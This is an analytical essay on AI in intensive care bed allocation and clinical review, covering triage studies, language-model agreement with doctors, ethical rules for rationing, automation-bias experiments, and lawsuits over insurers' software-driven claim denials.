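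Doctors can also rule out intensive care before a patient needs it. *Association between critical care occupancy and code status decisions during resource scarcity* (Bex, Guinness and colleagues, 2025) studied 2,122 adults with COVID-19 at Geneva's university hospital in 2020. Staff there record a code for which treatments a patient should receive if they get worse, and some codes exclude intensive care. When critical care was above its normal capacity, the odds that a new patient would receive such a code were 1.6 to 1.7 times as high, after the researchers allowed for age, illness and other factors. Only five of the 357 patients with such a code later entered intensive care.

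The Hospitalist summarises a similar finding from Canada, where Stelfox and colleagues (2012) studied hospital patients who suddenly deteriorated. When more than two intensive care beds were free, 21.4% of these patients got one, and doctors changed the goals of care for 8.5%, generally towards less aggressive treatment. When no beds were free, 11.6% got an intensive care bed and doctors changed the goals of care for 14.9%.

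When there are enough beds, a doctor asks whether intensive care would help a patient enough to justify the distress it causes. When beds run short, the doctor must compare patients and may refuse someone who would clearly benefit. The Geneva and Canadian findings suggest that doctors sometimes make this comparison without recording it. Bex and colleagues point out that the patient, and even the doctor, may not realise that the shortage influenced the decision.

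### ICUPASS: ten written cases and 83 clinicians

In *The ICUPASS Study*, Chacko, Kanna and colleagues (2026) gave ten written cases to 83 clinicians in the English West Midlands, nearly all of them intensive care staff. Forty-seven were senior doctors who decide on admissions, and the rest were mostly nurses and junior doctors. Each person rated how likely they would be to admit each patient on a 10-point scale. A separate panel of eight consultants had already classed four cases as clear admissions, three as clear refusals and three as ambiguous.

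The middle half of the ratings spanned six points (an interquartile range of 6). Chacko and colleagues interpret this as a lack of consensus that persisted even among senior doctors. But the figure pools the ratings of all 83 people across all ten cases, so it also reflects differences between the cases. If everyone had agreed perfectly, rating clear admissions 8, ambiguous cases 5 and clear refusals 2, the interquartile range would still have been 6.

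The senior doctors' ratings for each type of case are more informative:

| Type of case | Median rating | Interquartile range |
|---|---|---|
| Clear admission | 7 | 4 |
| Ambiguous | 4 | 4 |
| Clear refusal | 2 | 2 |
| All ten cases | 5 | 5 |

Senior doctors disagreed widely about one supposedly clear admission. Their median rating was 7 and the interquartile range was 6, so at least a quarter of them rated it 4 or lower. They agreed much more about one of the clear refusals, where the median and the interquartile range were both 1. Whether a patient gets a bed may therefore depend on who is on duty, though less so when doctors see little prospect of benefit.

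The cases left out what the patient and family wanted, and some of the variation may come from doctors making different assumptions about their wishes. The doctors may also have meant different things by "futility", the most common reason for refusal. One doctor may call treatment futile because the patient will almost certainly die, and another because the patient would survive in a state the doctor considers unacceptable.

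The median rating fell from 5 to 3 when the researchers asked people to imagine unlimited resources. Chacko and colleagues suggest that better-staffed wards could look after some patients who now go to intensive care because there is no safe alternative. If so, understaffed wards cause some of the shortage of intensive care beds, and software that ranks patients for those beds wouldn't fix that.

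This disagreement is a reason to want AI. If one doctor would admit a patient and another would refuse, a program that always treats the same facts the same way looks fairer. Chacko and colleagues suggest that AI could help standardise care in ambiguous cases.

The same disagreement makes such a program hard to test. Researchers could compare IDx-DR's results with expert gradings of the same eyes. But in an ambiguous triage case, a program might agree with half the senior doctors and disagree with the other half, and its developers would have no way to tell which half was right. They could measure the program against the majority view, but the majority could be wrong. AI is therefore easiest to test on cases where doctors already agree and need it least.

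### Two language models on discharge decisions

Turan, Baydemir and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of two large language models for intensive care unit discharge decisions*, tested ChatGPT and Gemini on 398 patients at a Turkish hospital. They gave the models each patient's details and asked whether to discharge the patient, but the doctors never saw the answers.

ChatGPT agreed with the doctors on 347 patients, or 87.2%. Some of that agreement would have happened by chance, because both chose discharge more than half the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

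κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The doctors discharged 241 of the 398 patients, and ChatGPT would have discharged 224. They agreed on 87.2% of patients, but would have agreed on about 51.3% if each had discharged the same number at random. Kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, is therefore (0.872 − 0.513) / (1 − 0.513), or 0.737. Gemini agreed with the doctors on 66.3% of patients, for a kappa of 0.379. It would have kept 128 of the 241 patients the doctors discharged, which might be cautious in a quiet unit but would block beds in a full one.

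Turan and colleagues used a customised version of ChatGPT with detailed instructions based on discharge guidelines, but they used Gemini in its default form, so the figures don't show that ChatGPT was the better model. The ChatGPT version ran on GPT-4, which OpenAI first released in 2023, and Gemini 2.5 Flash dates from 2025. Much stronger models have since replaced both.

Many of the decisions were also easy. Of the 157 patients in the comparison group, who stayed in intensive care or died there, 96 were on a ventilator, while none of the 241 discharged patients were. A simple rule of discharging everyone not on a ventilator would have matched the doctors' decisions for 337 of the 398 patients. Its kappa of 0.66 is far better than Gemini's and not much worse than ChatGPT's.

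In borderline patients, kappa fell to 0.343 for ChatGPT and 0.067 for Gemini. The published percentages imply that there were 125 such patients, of whom the doctors kept 23. ChatGPT would have discharged ten of those 23. Discharging all 125 would have matched the doctors more often than ChatGPT did (81.6% against 77.6%), but with a kappa of zero, because it involves no judgement about individual patients.

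A much larger study covers emergency triage, where staff decide how urgently each new arrival needs care. *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?* (Nedos, Zagalioti and colleagues, 2026) compared seven language models' ratings with doctors' ratings on a five-level scale, using 39,375 cases from a Greek hospital. It measured agreement with a weighted kappa, which penalises larger disagreements more heavily. DeepSeek v3.1 scored highest at 0.467, conventionally considered moderate agreement, and the fast version of GPT-5 scored lowest at 0.176. The models generally rated patients as more urgent than the doctors did. When predicting who needed admission to hospital, however, the slower "thinking" version of GPT-5 tended to predict discharge for patients whom the doctors admitted.

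These models date from 2025, and each received the same simple instructions. Newer models might agree with doctors much more often. But as with IntelliLung's ventilator settings, a system that makes better decisions than the doctors would score lower for disagreeing with them.

### Predicting who will become critically ill

Researchers can avoid this problem by comparing predictions with what later happened to patients. They often report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC), which is the chance that the model gave a higher risk score to a randomly chosen patient who became critically ill than to a randomly chosen patient who didn't. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

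HospiMedica's *AI Can Prioritize Emergency Department Patients Requiring Urgent Treatment* describes an earlier experiment in which a language model directly compared pairs of patients and picked the more severely ill one in 89% of pairs. In a subset of 500 pairs, the model was right 88% of the time, compared with 86% for a physician.

Ashour and El-Banna (2026) pooled four studies of AI triage in adult emergency departments and found an AUC of 0.874 for predicting critical care or deterioration. This means that when comparing a patient who had one of these outcomes with a patient who did not, the models ranked the wrong patient as higher risk about one time in eight. In a new setting, the AUC would be expected to fall between 0.803 and 0.922.

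Ashour and El-Banna also modelled the use of such systems, and projected 12 to 38 fewer missed critical illnesses and 45 to 120 more unnecessary escalations for every 10,000 emergency visits. Nobody has observed these effects, and the projections depend on assumptions about how common critical illness is and where a hospital sets the threshold. At the extremes of both ranges, a hospital could escalate about one to ten more patients unnecessarily for each additional critical illness it caught. In an emergency department, an unnecessary escalation would mostly take up staff time and make other patients wait. If it filled the last intensive care bed, a patient who needed that bed could die.

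A high AUC also doesn't mean that the predicted risks are right. Dam, de Bruin and colleagues (2025), in *ICU readmission and mortality risk prediction*, studied Pacmed Critical, which three Dutch hospitals use to help decide on discharge. It predicts whether a patient will return to intensive care or die within seven days of leaving. Each hospital's model had an AUC between 0.71 and 0.77 on that hospital's own data.

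The researchers then tested a model from one hospital on heart surgery patients at another. Its AUC was 0.76, but it predicted an average risk of 8.5% when the actual figure was 2.2%. The AUC depends only on how the model ranks patients by risk, so multiplying every patient's risk by the same number doesn't change it. An overestimate this large would still matter a great deal to a doctor deciding whether a patient could safely leave, so the researchers recommend careful local calibration before a hospital uses such a model.

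### A triage tool in use, and the trials in intensive care

Andrew Taylor, Scott Levin and others have studied an AI triage tool that three emergency departments in one US health system introduced between 2021 and 2023. Levin, Steinhart and colleagues (2026) explain how it works in *AI-Based Triage Decision Support*. The tool uses a patient's age, sex, vital signs, main complaint, medical problems and means of arrival to predict three outcomes: critical care, emergency surgery and admission to hospital. It then applies thresholds to these predictions to recommend an urgency level from 1 to 5. The nurse sees the recommendation with an explanation and chooses the level, so the tool is at A1 on Liu and Liu's scale.

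After the hospitals introduced the tool, the share of patients in the two least urgent levels rose from 23.9% to 35.4%. The median visit became 19 minutes shorter, and the researchers attribute about 16 of those minutes to the tool. They compared periods before and after its introduction without randomising patients, so other changes may have contributed. Some of the researchers work for the diagnostics company Danaher. The benefit came largely from sending people with minor problems to faster areas, and a mistake there is much less dangerous than a mistake about who receives a ventilator.

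*Artificial intelligence and computerized decision support in adult intensive care* (Munoz, Fernandez-Araujo and Ruiz-Cacho, 2026) reviewed ten randomised trials with about 100,000 patients, five of AI and five of other decision-support software. Eight trials reported improvements in some part of the care process, such as how early staff recognised deterioration, but only two reported fewer deaths. One of those tested a sepsis prediction model and the other an early-warning system. Both types of system help staff notice that a patient is getting worse, which doesn't require choosing between patients.

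A planned US trial, the MetroWest Artificial Intelligence Research Workgroup's *Point-of-Care AI Assistance and Critical Care Outcomes*, will give doctors advice from ChatGPT-5 for some of about 1,000 intensive care patients. The advice covers diagnosis and treatment after admission, so the trial won't test decisions about who gets a bed either.

### Three patients and one bed

Suppose that a future program could predict survival perfectly, both with and without intensive care. Three patients need the last bed:

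| Patient | Survival with the bed | Survival without it | Survival gained | Years a survivor would live | Life-years gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 40% | 10 points | 50 | 5.0 |
| B | 70% | 30% | 40 points | 12 | 4.8 |
| C | 85% | 80% | 5 points | 40 | 2.0 |

If the hospital gives the bed to the patient most likely to survive with it, it picks C. If it chooses the patient whose chance of survival the bed would raise most, it picks B. If it chooses by life-years gained, which is that increase multiplied by the years a survivor would live, it picks A.

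Picking C is hard to defend, because C would probably survive anyway. On average, 1.55 of the three patients would survive if C got the bed, compared with 1.6 if A did and 1.9 if B did. A hospital could easily adopt the rule that picks C by accident, because its records show how many admitted patients survived. A program trained on those records could rank all three patients' chances of surviving in intensive care perfectly, with an AUC of 1, and still give the bed to the patient who gains least from it.

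Choosing between A and B is a moral question. Someone who thinks every life counts equally would pick B, and someone who wants to save as many years of life as possible would pick A. Counting years favours younger people and works against anyone whose illness or disability shortens their life, which many people consider unjust. Others would draw lots, or give the bed to whoever would be worst off without it, who is also B.

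The choice also depends on how long each patient would stay. If A needed the bed for five days and B for 20, the hospital could treat four patients like A in the time it took to treat B. Treating those four would save the same number of lives on average, because four gains of 10 points equal one gain of 40, but about four times as many years of life.

Small prediction errors could also change which patient ranks first. If the bed improved A's chance of survival by 9.5 points instead of 10, A would gain 4.75 life-years, fewer than B. Better predictions would help a hospital apply its rule correctly, but the hospital would still have to decide which rule to adopt.

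### What happened to the patients without a bed

No hospital could fill in the table for real patients, because each patient either gets a bed or doesn't, and the records contain only the outcome that followed. If a doctor refuses someone as too sick and they die, the death seems to confirm the decision, even if intensive care would have saved them.

Suppose 100 patients have the same lung disease, and a bed raises their chance of survival from 10% to 30%. Doctors consider the disease nearly hopeless, so they admit ten patients and refuse 90. On average, three of the admitted patients and nine of the others survive, for a total of 12. A program trained on these records would predict 12% survival for the next patient with the disease. A doctor who saw that figure might refuse even more patients, pushing recorded survival closer to 10%.

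Developers could instead compare admitted patients with refused ones, which in this example would show the true difference of 30% against 10%. In practice, doctors admit the patients they expect to do best, so the two groups would differ in other ways. A randomised trial would solve this problem, but it would be ethical only for patients whom doctors are unsure about.

Studying full units partly avoids the problem, because patients whom doctors refuse only for lack of a bed may resemble those they admit. Robert and colleagues cite earlier research, including their own, that linked such refusals to more deaths. Stelfox and colleagues found no link between hospital deaths and the number of free beds. But when the units were full, only about ten fewer patients per 100 went to intensive care. If a bed cut each of those patients' risk of death by ten percentage points, there would be one extra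 death per 100 patients, which a study of about 3,500 people could easily miss.

Past decisions can also affect the outcome data that a program learns from. The tool that Levin and colleagues studied counts a patient as needing critical care if they die in hospital or enter intensive care. If doctors wrongly refused intensive care to certain patients who then survived with lasting harm, the data would record them as not having needed critical care.

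Some of these past decisions may have been unfair. *Socioeconomic factors and non-admission to the intensive care unit decisions* (Sotoodeh, Hedberg and colleagues, 2026) studied 20,764 people hospitalized with COVID-19 in Stockholm. Patients with only primary education were 20% more likely than those with higher education to have a recorded decision against intensive care, after adjusting for age, illness and bed occupancy. In a Geneva study, patients with private hospital insurance had about half the odds of having a code that excluded intensive care. Neither study proves discrimination, because the patients may have differed in their wishes or in ways the records didn't capture. A program trained on such data could still reproduce the pattern and present it as a medical prediction.

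Dam and colleagues excluded patients in palliative care and those with orders against resuscitation or intubation. That makes sense for predicting unexpected returns to intensive care, but their results provide little evidence about patients whose treatment goals are in dispute.

### Pandemic plans for rationing by score

Hospitals had plans for allocating beds and ventilators by numerical score well before today's AI. Several US states drew up protocols that relied on the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA), which gives 0 to 4 points for each of six organ systems. Specialists created SOFA in the 1990s to describe how organ failure develops, and planners later used it to rank patients. A high score indicates that a patient is very ill, but it doesn't measure how much a bed would help them. Giving priority to patients with the lowest scores could favour someone like patient C.

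In England, national guidance in March 2020 called for doctors to assess frailty when deciding whether to admit a patient to intensive care. Disability groups objected that the frailty scale would count against otherwise healthy people who needed everyday help because of a stable disability. Within days, the guideline's publisher changed it so that the scale would not be applied to them. People outside the hospitals could see the problem because the scale was public and simple, which would have been harder with a program that combined dozens of measurements.

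Switzerland's medical academy published three-level triage guidelines, but the authorities never officially applied them. Bex and colleagues attribute this to the possible political consequences and to the fact that scarcity varied by region and over time. The Geneva records suggest that doctors rationed intensive care anyway, by giving more patients codes that excluded it, and without an official rule patients had nothing specific to challenge.

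### How far automation could go

That hidden rationing is a good argument for more automation. A hospital could publish its rule, have software apply it the same way to every patient, and record each result. The public could then debate the rule. At present, a patient's chance of getting a bed may depend on which doctor is on duty, how full the unit is and perhaps the patient's education.

Software is also fast, and a person doesn't always improve its predictions. epocrates reports a study by Nover and colleagues (2025) in which a model correctly predicted hospital admission for 85.4% of 46,912 emergency visits, compared with 81.6% for nurses. Combining the nurses' predictions with the model's didn't improve accuracy. If that were also true in intensive care, waiting for a doctor to approve each prediction would cause delay without improving accuracy.

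Automation might also relieve doctors of a distressing task. Sauvage, Guillon and Mamzer interviewed ten French intensive care doctors, who often described discomfort with uncertain cases. The doctors hoped AI would counteract their biases and add to their knowledge, but feared the decision would lose its humanity.

Publishing a rule doesn't require letting software make the final decision, because doctors could apply the same rule and explain any exceptions. Software can make a prediction in seconds, which is a reason to automate that step, but a doctor still needs time to examine the patient and talk to the family. Emergency staff can often begin treatment in the meantime. Nover and colleagues scored predictions against whether the hospital admitted the patient, so the model may have been better than the nurses at predicting other clinicians' decisions without being better at judging who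 needed admission.

Consistency is valuable only if the rule and the predictions are sound. *Phase-Based Dynamic Prediction of Delayed Cerebral Ischemia After Aneurysmal Subarachnoid Hemorrhage* compared a ChatGPT model with two intensive care specialists in predicting a complication of bleeding around the brain. The model's answers were highly reproducible, but its stated confidence did not reliably indicate whether it was right. As with the prescribing software in Utah, a flaw in one program could affect every patient it assesses.

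The claim that software would relieve distress is also doubtful. In ICUPASS, staff who don't make admission decisions reported more stress than the senior doctors who do, with a median of 5 against 4. Chacko and colleagues suggest that some of this stress comes from disagreeing with a decision and being unable to change it. If software allocated the beds, senior doctors could be in that position too.

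Software could still support the decision by warning staff about deteriorating patients, listing those who may be ready to leave, and estimating each patient's chances with and without a bed, including the uncertainty of those estimates. It could also point out when a doctor's choice differs from what colleagues usually do in similar cases. The remaining risk is automation bias, which researchers have tested for by giving doctors unsafe advice.

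### What a human decision requires here

Before deciding who gets a bed, a person must find out whether the patient wants intensive care and what kind of life they would accept afterwards, because vital signs can't reveal either. *Evaluation of the decision-making process leading to non-admission* (Leiva Rojas, Meunier-Beillard and colleagues, 2018) sets out conditions for refusing a bed in France. The patient should agree directly, through written instructions or through their family. If the patient can't decide, several clinicians should reach the decision together. They should also consult someone from outside the team and document the process in the patient's file.

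Such agreement is realistic when treatment would do more harm than good. It is much harder to get when the unit is full, since few people would agree to go without a bed that might save them. The doctor then owes the patient or family an honest reason, and the record should state whether the refusal was for medical reasons or for lack of a bed. A family can question a reason such as "the unit is full, and another patient is likely to gain more", but they cannot question "the score was 62" unless someone can explain what the score measures and why the hospital gives it priority.

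The decision also needs more than a few seconds of a doctor's attention. In Sweden, at least two licensed professionals, including a physician, must assess the case before intensive care is withheld, and the responsible physician must document the decision thoroughly.

Hospitals have to decide appeals within hours, because a patient refused a ventilator may die by the next day. A second specialist therefore needs to be on call with the power to reverse the triage decision, and staff should reconsider refused patients whenever a bed becomes free.

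The patient's record should name the doctor who made the decision, and that doctor must be free to reject the software's ranking. But the doctor shouldn't have to answer alone for a rule that managers chose months earlier. If a hospital decides to prioritize saving the most years of life over saving the most lives, the people who made that choice should also be named as responsible for it.

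## Does human review catch the AI's mistakes?

Letting doctors reject an AI's recommendations protects patients only if the doctors can tell when the AI is wrong. Researchers test this by giving clinicians AI advice that contains known errors. Clinicians have caught from about a fifth to more than four-fifths of the errors, depending on the task.

Human-factors researchers first described automation bias in aviation, according to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) uses a definition that includes failing to look for contradictory evidence, so a doctor can show the bias without noticing any sign that the AI is wrong. The opposite mistake, rejecting good advice, attracts less attention but can harm a patient just as much.

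### Intensive care doctors and dangerous doses

In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) put 38 intensive care doctors in a simulated ward in London. Each doctor saw six simulated patients with sepsis. A mannequin served as the patient, with a working monitor and a paper chart, and a researcher played the nurse. The doctor chose doses of fluid and of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure, for the next hour. A screen then displayed the AI's recommended doses, and the doctor could revise their own. The doctor then said whether they would stop the AI's recommended doses if a machine were about to give them automatically.

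The researchers had invented all six recommendations. Four were safe, and two were for far too much or too little of a drug. One of the dangerous ones was to sharply increase the vasopressor dose for a patient with infected, leaking heart valves whose blood pressure was already high.

| AI recommendation | Times shown | Doctor would stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 76 | 63 (83%) |
| Safe | 152 | 44 (29%) |

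The paper's abstract gives 92% for unsafe advice, but that includes doctors who asked for a senior colleague's opinion. The 29% for safe advice excludes such requests, so 83% is the fairer comparison. Asking for help is still sensible, and doctors did it more often after unsafe advice (57%) than after safe advice (36%). For one unsafe recommendation per doctor, the nurse followed a script and tried up to three times to change the doctor's mind. Only two doctors, both junior, decided to stop the dose and then let it go ahead.

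The conditions favoured the doctors. They had no time pressure, the dangerous doses were extreme, and a third of the recommendations were unsafe, far more than anyone would accept from a real product. Even so, the doctors would have let 13 of the 76 dangerous recommendations through, and in some of these cases they would also have asked for a second opinion.

This experiment found no sign that an AI's explanations alerted doctors to unsafe advice, although developers often suggest including explanations so that doctors can spot bad reasoning. The screen displayed four kinds of explanation, and 19 of the doctors wore working eye-tracking glasses. Nagendran and colleagues found that these doctors looked at the AI's screen more when the advice was unsafe, but not clearly more at the explanations. The doctors also didn't go back to the chart or the monitor more often. With only 19 doctors, the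 study could have missed a modest difference.

Doctors can also improve on poor AI advice in harder cases. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) used an AI system whose recommendations were better overall than the original clinicians' decisions for 6,928 patients, but significantly worse in complex cases. The study gave 228 US critical care physicians six complex decisions. Physicians who saw a simple recommendation chose the best treatment 56.3% of the time, compared with 31.8% if they had always followed the AI.

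Less prescriptive advice, which left more of the reasoning to physicians, led to worse decisions (42.9%). The researchers suggest that a plain recommendation, even a weak one, prompted physicians to reconsider their own assessment. If so, this benefit of AI advice depends little on whether the advice is right.

### Errors planted in a language model's advice

A 2025 trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested whether training protects doctors from accepting AI errors. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half the physicians, the researchers had deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations.

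Physicians who received unaltered advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those who received the flawed advice. After adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The flawed advice contained errors in only three of the six cases, so if scores on the other three were unaffected, the loss on the flawed cases was about 28 points. Nobody in the trial worked without AI, so it can't show whether the flawed advice was worse than no advice. It does show that 20 hours of training doesn't guarantee that physicians will catch the AI's mistakes.

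The results were even starker in mammography. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion, with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
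|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

More experienced readers did better on the mammograms the AI got wrong, but even the most experienced group misrated more than half of them. A wrong rating doesn't always mean a missed cancer, and an AI that was wrong on 30% of mammograms would never reach a clinic. A more recent simulation with 20 radiology residents, *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, also found that more training protected against automation bias, although the residents read written descriptions instead of images.

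Pathologists have done much better at catching AI errors. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which the AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings. In 12 cases, a pathologist made a wrong diagnosis by adopting the AI's error.

In those 12 readings, following the AI made the diagnosis less accurate, but the AI was wrong so rarely that the total harm was small. Another pathology experiment, *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), put the rate of automation bias at about 7%.

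These rates differ partly because the experiments count different things, but the task probably matters too. An intensive care doctor can recognise a tenfold overdose without help, while a radiologist choosing between neighbouring points on a scale of suspicion has much less to check the AI's suggestion against.

### When the AI alone beats the AI with a reviewer

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, measured both kinds of mistake. They asked 46 physicians in dermatology to answer 16 multiple-choice questions each, then showed them the answer from an AI system called CORA and the sources it cited. The physicians judged whether each source supported CORA's answer and could then change their own answer.

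When a physician was wrong and CORA was right, the physician switched to the right answer 64.3% of the time. When the physician was right and CORA was wrong, the physician kept the right answer 64.6% of the time. The published counts also make it possible to work out how CORA would have scored alone:

| Who answers | Correct out of 736 |
|---|---|
| Physicians alone | 521 (70.8%) |
| Physicians after seeing CORA's answer | 608 (82.6%) |
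| CORA alone | 644 (87.5%) |

CORA helped the physicians a great deal, but their review made its answers less accurate. Their final answers were right on 31 of the 92 questions that CORA got wrong, but wrong on 67 that it got right.

Answering multiple-choice questions is very different from examining a patient with a rash, and some of these public questions may have been in CORA's training data. On open-ended questions from recent case reports, a version built on a model from the same family scored only 62.2%. The multiple-choice result still undermines the assumption that adding a doctor can only make an AI safer.

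When physicians saw no support in the citations for a wrong CORA answer, they kept their own right answer in 23 of 25 cases, but when they thought a citation supported the wrong answer, they kept their own in only 8 of 23. The researchers didn't assign good and bad citations at random, so the errors that seemed well supported may also have been harder to spot. Even so, checking the sources did not reliably protect these physicians from accepting wrong answers.

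*Comparing Machine Learning and Nurse Predictions for Hospital Admissions* (Nover, Bai and colleagues, 2025), a Mount Sinai study, seems to support the same conclusion. Its model was better than triage nurses (85.4% against 81.6%) at predicting which emergency patients six New York hospitals would admit.

Accuracy overstates how well both the model and the nurses predicted admission. The published figures imply that the hospitals admitted about 20% of these patients, so someone who predicted "not admitted" every time would have been right about 80% of the time. Sensitivity, the share of admitted patients correctly identified, is more informative. It was 70.8% for the model and 64.8% for the nurses.

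Combining the nurses' predictions with the model's gave an accuracy of 86.2%, slightly below the 86.7% that the model reached alone at the same, stricter threshold. But the study didn't test human review, because a computer combined the predictions afterwards and no nurse saw the model's. The model also used the nurses' own triage notes and urgency ratings, and the urgency rating was among its strongest predictors. It therefore already included much of what the nurses knew, which may be why adding their yes-or-no vote didn't improve accuracy. A nurse who overruled the model only when she had noticed something unusual might still have improved it.

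### Cigna and the 1.2-second review

The doctors in the London experiment had several minutes for each patient. Reviewers at a large health insurer may have far less time. Two American lawsuits concern what such reviewers actually do. The decisions are about payment, but a refusal can end a patient's treatment.

ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna had denied more than 300,000 claims over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Software called PxDx compared each procedure with the diagnoses Cigna accepted as reasons for it, and doctors signed off on denying the mismatches in batches. At that speed, 300,000 denials take 100 hours of doctors' time, compared with 5,000 hours at a minute each.

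The plaintiffs allege in the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025) that Cigna's doctors used PxDx to deny thousands of claims "en masse without meaningful medical review". Cigna (2025) denies that its decisions broke federal benefits law and that PxDx is an "algorithm". PxDx may well be too simple to call AI, but if the reported average review time is right, the doctors can't have judged most of these cases individually.

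In March 2025 the judge let claims of breach of fiduciary duty and unfair competition proceed, citing Cigna's requirement that a doctor evaluate whether care is needed, according to Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025). He dismissed other claims. InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* reports that he agreed with Cigna that three plaintiffs lacked standing to claim that PxDx had denied their treatment.

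By August 2026, two named plaintiffs remained and Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. That month, the parties' *Joint Stipulation* (2026) proposed giving the plaintiffs until 29 October to ask the court to certify a class action. The existing schedule set the trial for November 2027. A second class action over PxDx is under way in Connecticut.

### UnitedHealth and nH Predict

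The other lawsuit concerns nH Predict, a program that UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth uses in connection with care in skilled nursing facilities, where many older patients recover after leaving hospital. The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth used it in place of doctors to deny coverage. UnitedHealth calls the claim that nH Predict makes coverage decisions a "faulty premise", according to the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026).

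A judge has ruled that federal law overrides several of the plaintiffs' state-law claims, but he let their contract claims continue. Those claims depend on whether UnitedHealth kept the promise in its policy documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. As in the Cigna case, the plaintiffs could pursue their claims because the insurer had committed to human review.

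The order also cites a Senate investigation that found UnitedHealth's denial rate for post-hospital care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. That doesn't show that the software caused the increase, because UnitedHealth began using naviHealth's staff and procedures at the same time.

The more widely shared claim that an AI has a "90% error rate" is even weaker. Potter (2026) responds to social media posts about it in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New*. The plaintiffs derive the figure from denials that patients appealed and won. If patients appeal 10 of 1,000 denials and win nine, the appeals have a 90% success rate. But patients with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so that rate doesn't show that 90% of the other 990 denials were also wrong.

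The consequences for staff who disagreed with the program may matter more. STAT reported in 2023 that managers wanted patients' stays to be within 1% of the length nH Predict projected. If that is true, employees had a reason to follow the prediction even when they thought a patient needed longer, and they would have had little authority to overrule it.

The court has ordered UnitedHealth to produce performance and pay records for the staff who recommend how much care to cover, and documents on whether it designed nH Predict to replace doctors' decisions. ArentFox Schiff's *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit* says the order suggests that courts may make insurers disclose how such tools work. But the judge let UnitedHealth withhold the program's source code, data and rules. Under the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending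 Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), the plaintiffs have until 31 December 2026 to seek class certification, and the case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027.

### Rules that reserve denials for clinicians

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, forbids health insurers from letting software deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed physician or another competent licensed professional must make that decision after considering the patient's history and circumstances and the treating clinician's recommendation. Software may still approve requests on its own. This difference protects patients, because a mistaken denial can leave them without treatment, while a mistaken approval mostly costs the insurer money.

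In Medicare's Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) programme, which began in six states in January 2026, technology companies use AI to help review requests for services that Medicare considers prone to waste, such as skin substitutes and some knee operations. A licensed clinician must make any decision to refuse a request. But Medicare pays the companies a share of the savings from the care they avert, so the clinicians who check refusals work for, or are paid by, a business that gains from refusals.

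There appears to be no public data yet on how long clinicians spend on each refusal under either rule, or how often they reject the software's recommendation. A rule that required only a clinician's signature would have permitted the process ProPublica described at Cigna. SB 1120 requires more than a signature, but a regulator would need records of reviewers' time and decisions to enforce the additional requirements. State law may also do little for patients on private Medicare plans like those in the nH Predict case, where federal law overrode several state-law claims.

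### Ways to make review work better

A common proposal is that clinicians record their own judgement before they see the AI's. The physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study did this, and they still gave up 17 of the 48 correct answers that CORA contradicted. Nobody in the study saw CORA's answer first, so it doesn't measure how much worse they might otherwise have done. Recording a first judgement does leave evidence of when the AI changed a clinician's mind. Hiding the AI's output entirely, as Danish breast screening does for its human reader, rules out automation bias, but the reader then has to do a full reading and the hospital saves less time.

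There is better evidence for warning clinicians about doubtful advice. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 follow-up to the Pakistan trial, 72 physicians received ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations on six cases, three of them with planted errors. Half the physicians also saw the model's usual accuracy and a traffic-light signal for each recommendation, based on ratings by three other language models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other half (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

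Both groups received flawed advice, so this trial tested a remedy, not whether the earlier result would replicate. It also can't separate the effect of the traffic light from that of the accuracy figure. If the other models were good at spotting the errors, a hospital might do better to withhold suspect recommendations automatically.

Withholding advice can also increase false negatives, as reported in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall but Increases False Negatives* (2025). Clinicians may take the absence of advice to mean that there is nothing to find. An explicit message that the AI could not assess the case might help, though a hospital would have to test that too.

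Limits on caseload make obvious sense, but there is little direct evidence that they help. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, time pressure didn't make automation bias more frequent, although there were few cases in which a change could show up. It did make pathologists rely more heavily on the AI, which could make their errors more serious. The doctors in Festor and colleagues' study saw six patients in about an hour, which reveals little about how they would treat the sixtieth recommendation of a shift. A minimum review time would prevent 1.2-second approvals, but it wouldn't ensure that a tired reviewer thinks about the case.

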